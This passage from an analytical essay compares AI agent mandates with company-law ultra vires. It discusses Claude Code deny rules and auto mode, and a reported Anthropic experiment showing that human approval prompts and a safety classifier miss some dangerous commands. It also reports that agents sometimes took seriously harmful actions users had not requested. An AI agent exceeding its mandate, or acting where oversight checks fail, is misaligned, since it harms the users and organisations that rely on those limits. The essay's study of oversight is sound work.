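Software limits are easy to write and check. Enforcing an objects clause could require a lawsuit, but a programmer can stop Claude Code from using a tool by adding one rule. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that such *deny rules* still work when the user has turned off almost every other check. Some actions, such as certain commands that delete important files, need approval in nearly every setting. An organisation can also require approval for selected connections to outside services.

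OpenAI gives organisations similar control. *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that can keep running when nobody is at work, but only within the permissions their organisation has set. A firm could let such an agent prepare reports overnight without giving it access to the payroll.

This differs from company law, but it doesn't determine whether mandates will loosen or tighten. Programmers have used the same rule-writing tools to permit nearly everything. A limit that is easy to set is also easy to remove, and an irritated user may remove it just when it is blocking something it was meant to block.

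The evidence from Claude Code nevertheless suggests that users can give up approving each action while firm prohibitions remain available in every mode. If the pet shop's owner stops approving orders but keeps the bank's £2,500 cap, the mandate is wider but still limited.

### The missing fear of a lawsuit

After ultra vires weakened, the threat of having to pay for a breach still restrained company directors. That threat does not directly restrain an AI agent, as Kolt's doubts about enforcement suggest.

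Personal liability also makes a human mandate narrower in practice than on paper. A shop manager with authority to do "anything profitable" might still phone the owner before borrowing £10,000, because the manager could lose the job if the loan went wrong. An AI agent with the same instruction has no such reason to hesitate. It may still ask if its developer has trained it to, but the owner cannot be sure how far that trained caution extends.

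The same mandate wording can give an AI agent more freedom than it gives a person. This supports the premise that AI mandates lack a restraint that still applies to company directors. But it doesn't show that deployers will write wider mandates, because a deployer who understands this difference has a good reason to write narrower ones.

Liability can still restrain the people and companies behind the software. It probably helps least with a personal agent, whose user gives the instructions and bears most of the losses.

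### When looser is safer

One can predict that mandates will loosen without judging that they should. Looser mandates would not necessarily do harm, because other controls may work better than the ones people abandon. Anthropic tested this possibility before it changed Claude Code's default.

In the experiment, as Wallstreetcn describes it, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers to complete coding tasks. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed an obviously dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

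Auto mode's classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. By subtraction, 110 dangerous commands got past both. A person and the classifier together would therefore have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

This is strong evidence that routine approval protects people poorly, and it fits the court's observation in *Leib* that a broker could control an account even when the customer approved every trade. It is weaker evidence about people working on their own computers. Paid testers may have assumed that a test environment was safe, and Anthropic had an interest in a product that interrupts its users less.

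Anthropic also rescored real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not clearly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work, but the gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

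None of this shows that a classifier could run the pet shop's checks. Deleting a company's database is plainly dangerous, while buying 150 fish tanks is unwise only if the shop cannot sell them. To judge that, the classifier would need information about the shop's customers, its storage space and what the owner wants, whereas a limit on kinds of goods can be applied without it.

Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval, but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. Plans may need more changes, so the higher figure does not prove that users judge plans better. Still, people seem more willing to object when they can see the whole job. The pet shop's owner might do more good by reviewing a monthly buying plan for twenty minutes than by clicking "approve" on each order.

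Loosening mandates could still be unwise where mistakes cause large damage that is hard to reverse. Removing approval for a loan is riskier than removing it for a £15 order of cat litter, even if the AI agent makes the right choice equally often. Kulveit and colleagues' concern does not depend on mistakes. If thousands of firms each give reliable AI agents a little more control, every firm may be satisfied with its own decision while people in general lose influence over the economy.

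AI agents will most likely do more kinds of work and ask fewer questions. There is already good evidence of this in software development, and evidence is starting to appear in consumer products. The history of ultra vires gives much less reason to expect firm limits on spending, borrowing or deletion to disappear.

### What would test the prediction

Several developments would support the broader prediction that firm limits will erode too:

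- OpenAI stops requiring approval for each purchase, and most users set no spending limit or one far above what they normally spend.
- Users often raise their limits but seldom lower them, even after losing money.
- Organisations gradually delete the deny rules they wrote when they first adopted AI agents.
- Shops that now block AI agents admit them without checking what the agents may do.

Others would count against it:

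- Users who stop approving purchases replace their approval with limits on amounts and categories, and keep them.
- Banks or insurers refuse to cover losses from AI agents that have no written limits.
- Sellers routinely check an AI agent's permission before they accept an order.
- Businesses write more detailed mandates as the sums that their AI agents handle grow.

A fall in the number of approval prompts would fit both lists, so it would not settle the question. Researchers would need to follow the same deployers for several years and record their spending caps, forbidden actions and connected accounts, as well as how often they click "approve". They would also need to record what each limit replaced, because a £6,000 monthly cap loosens the mandate if a shop previously approved every order but tightens it if the shop had no limit.
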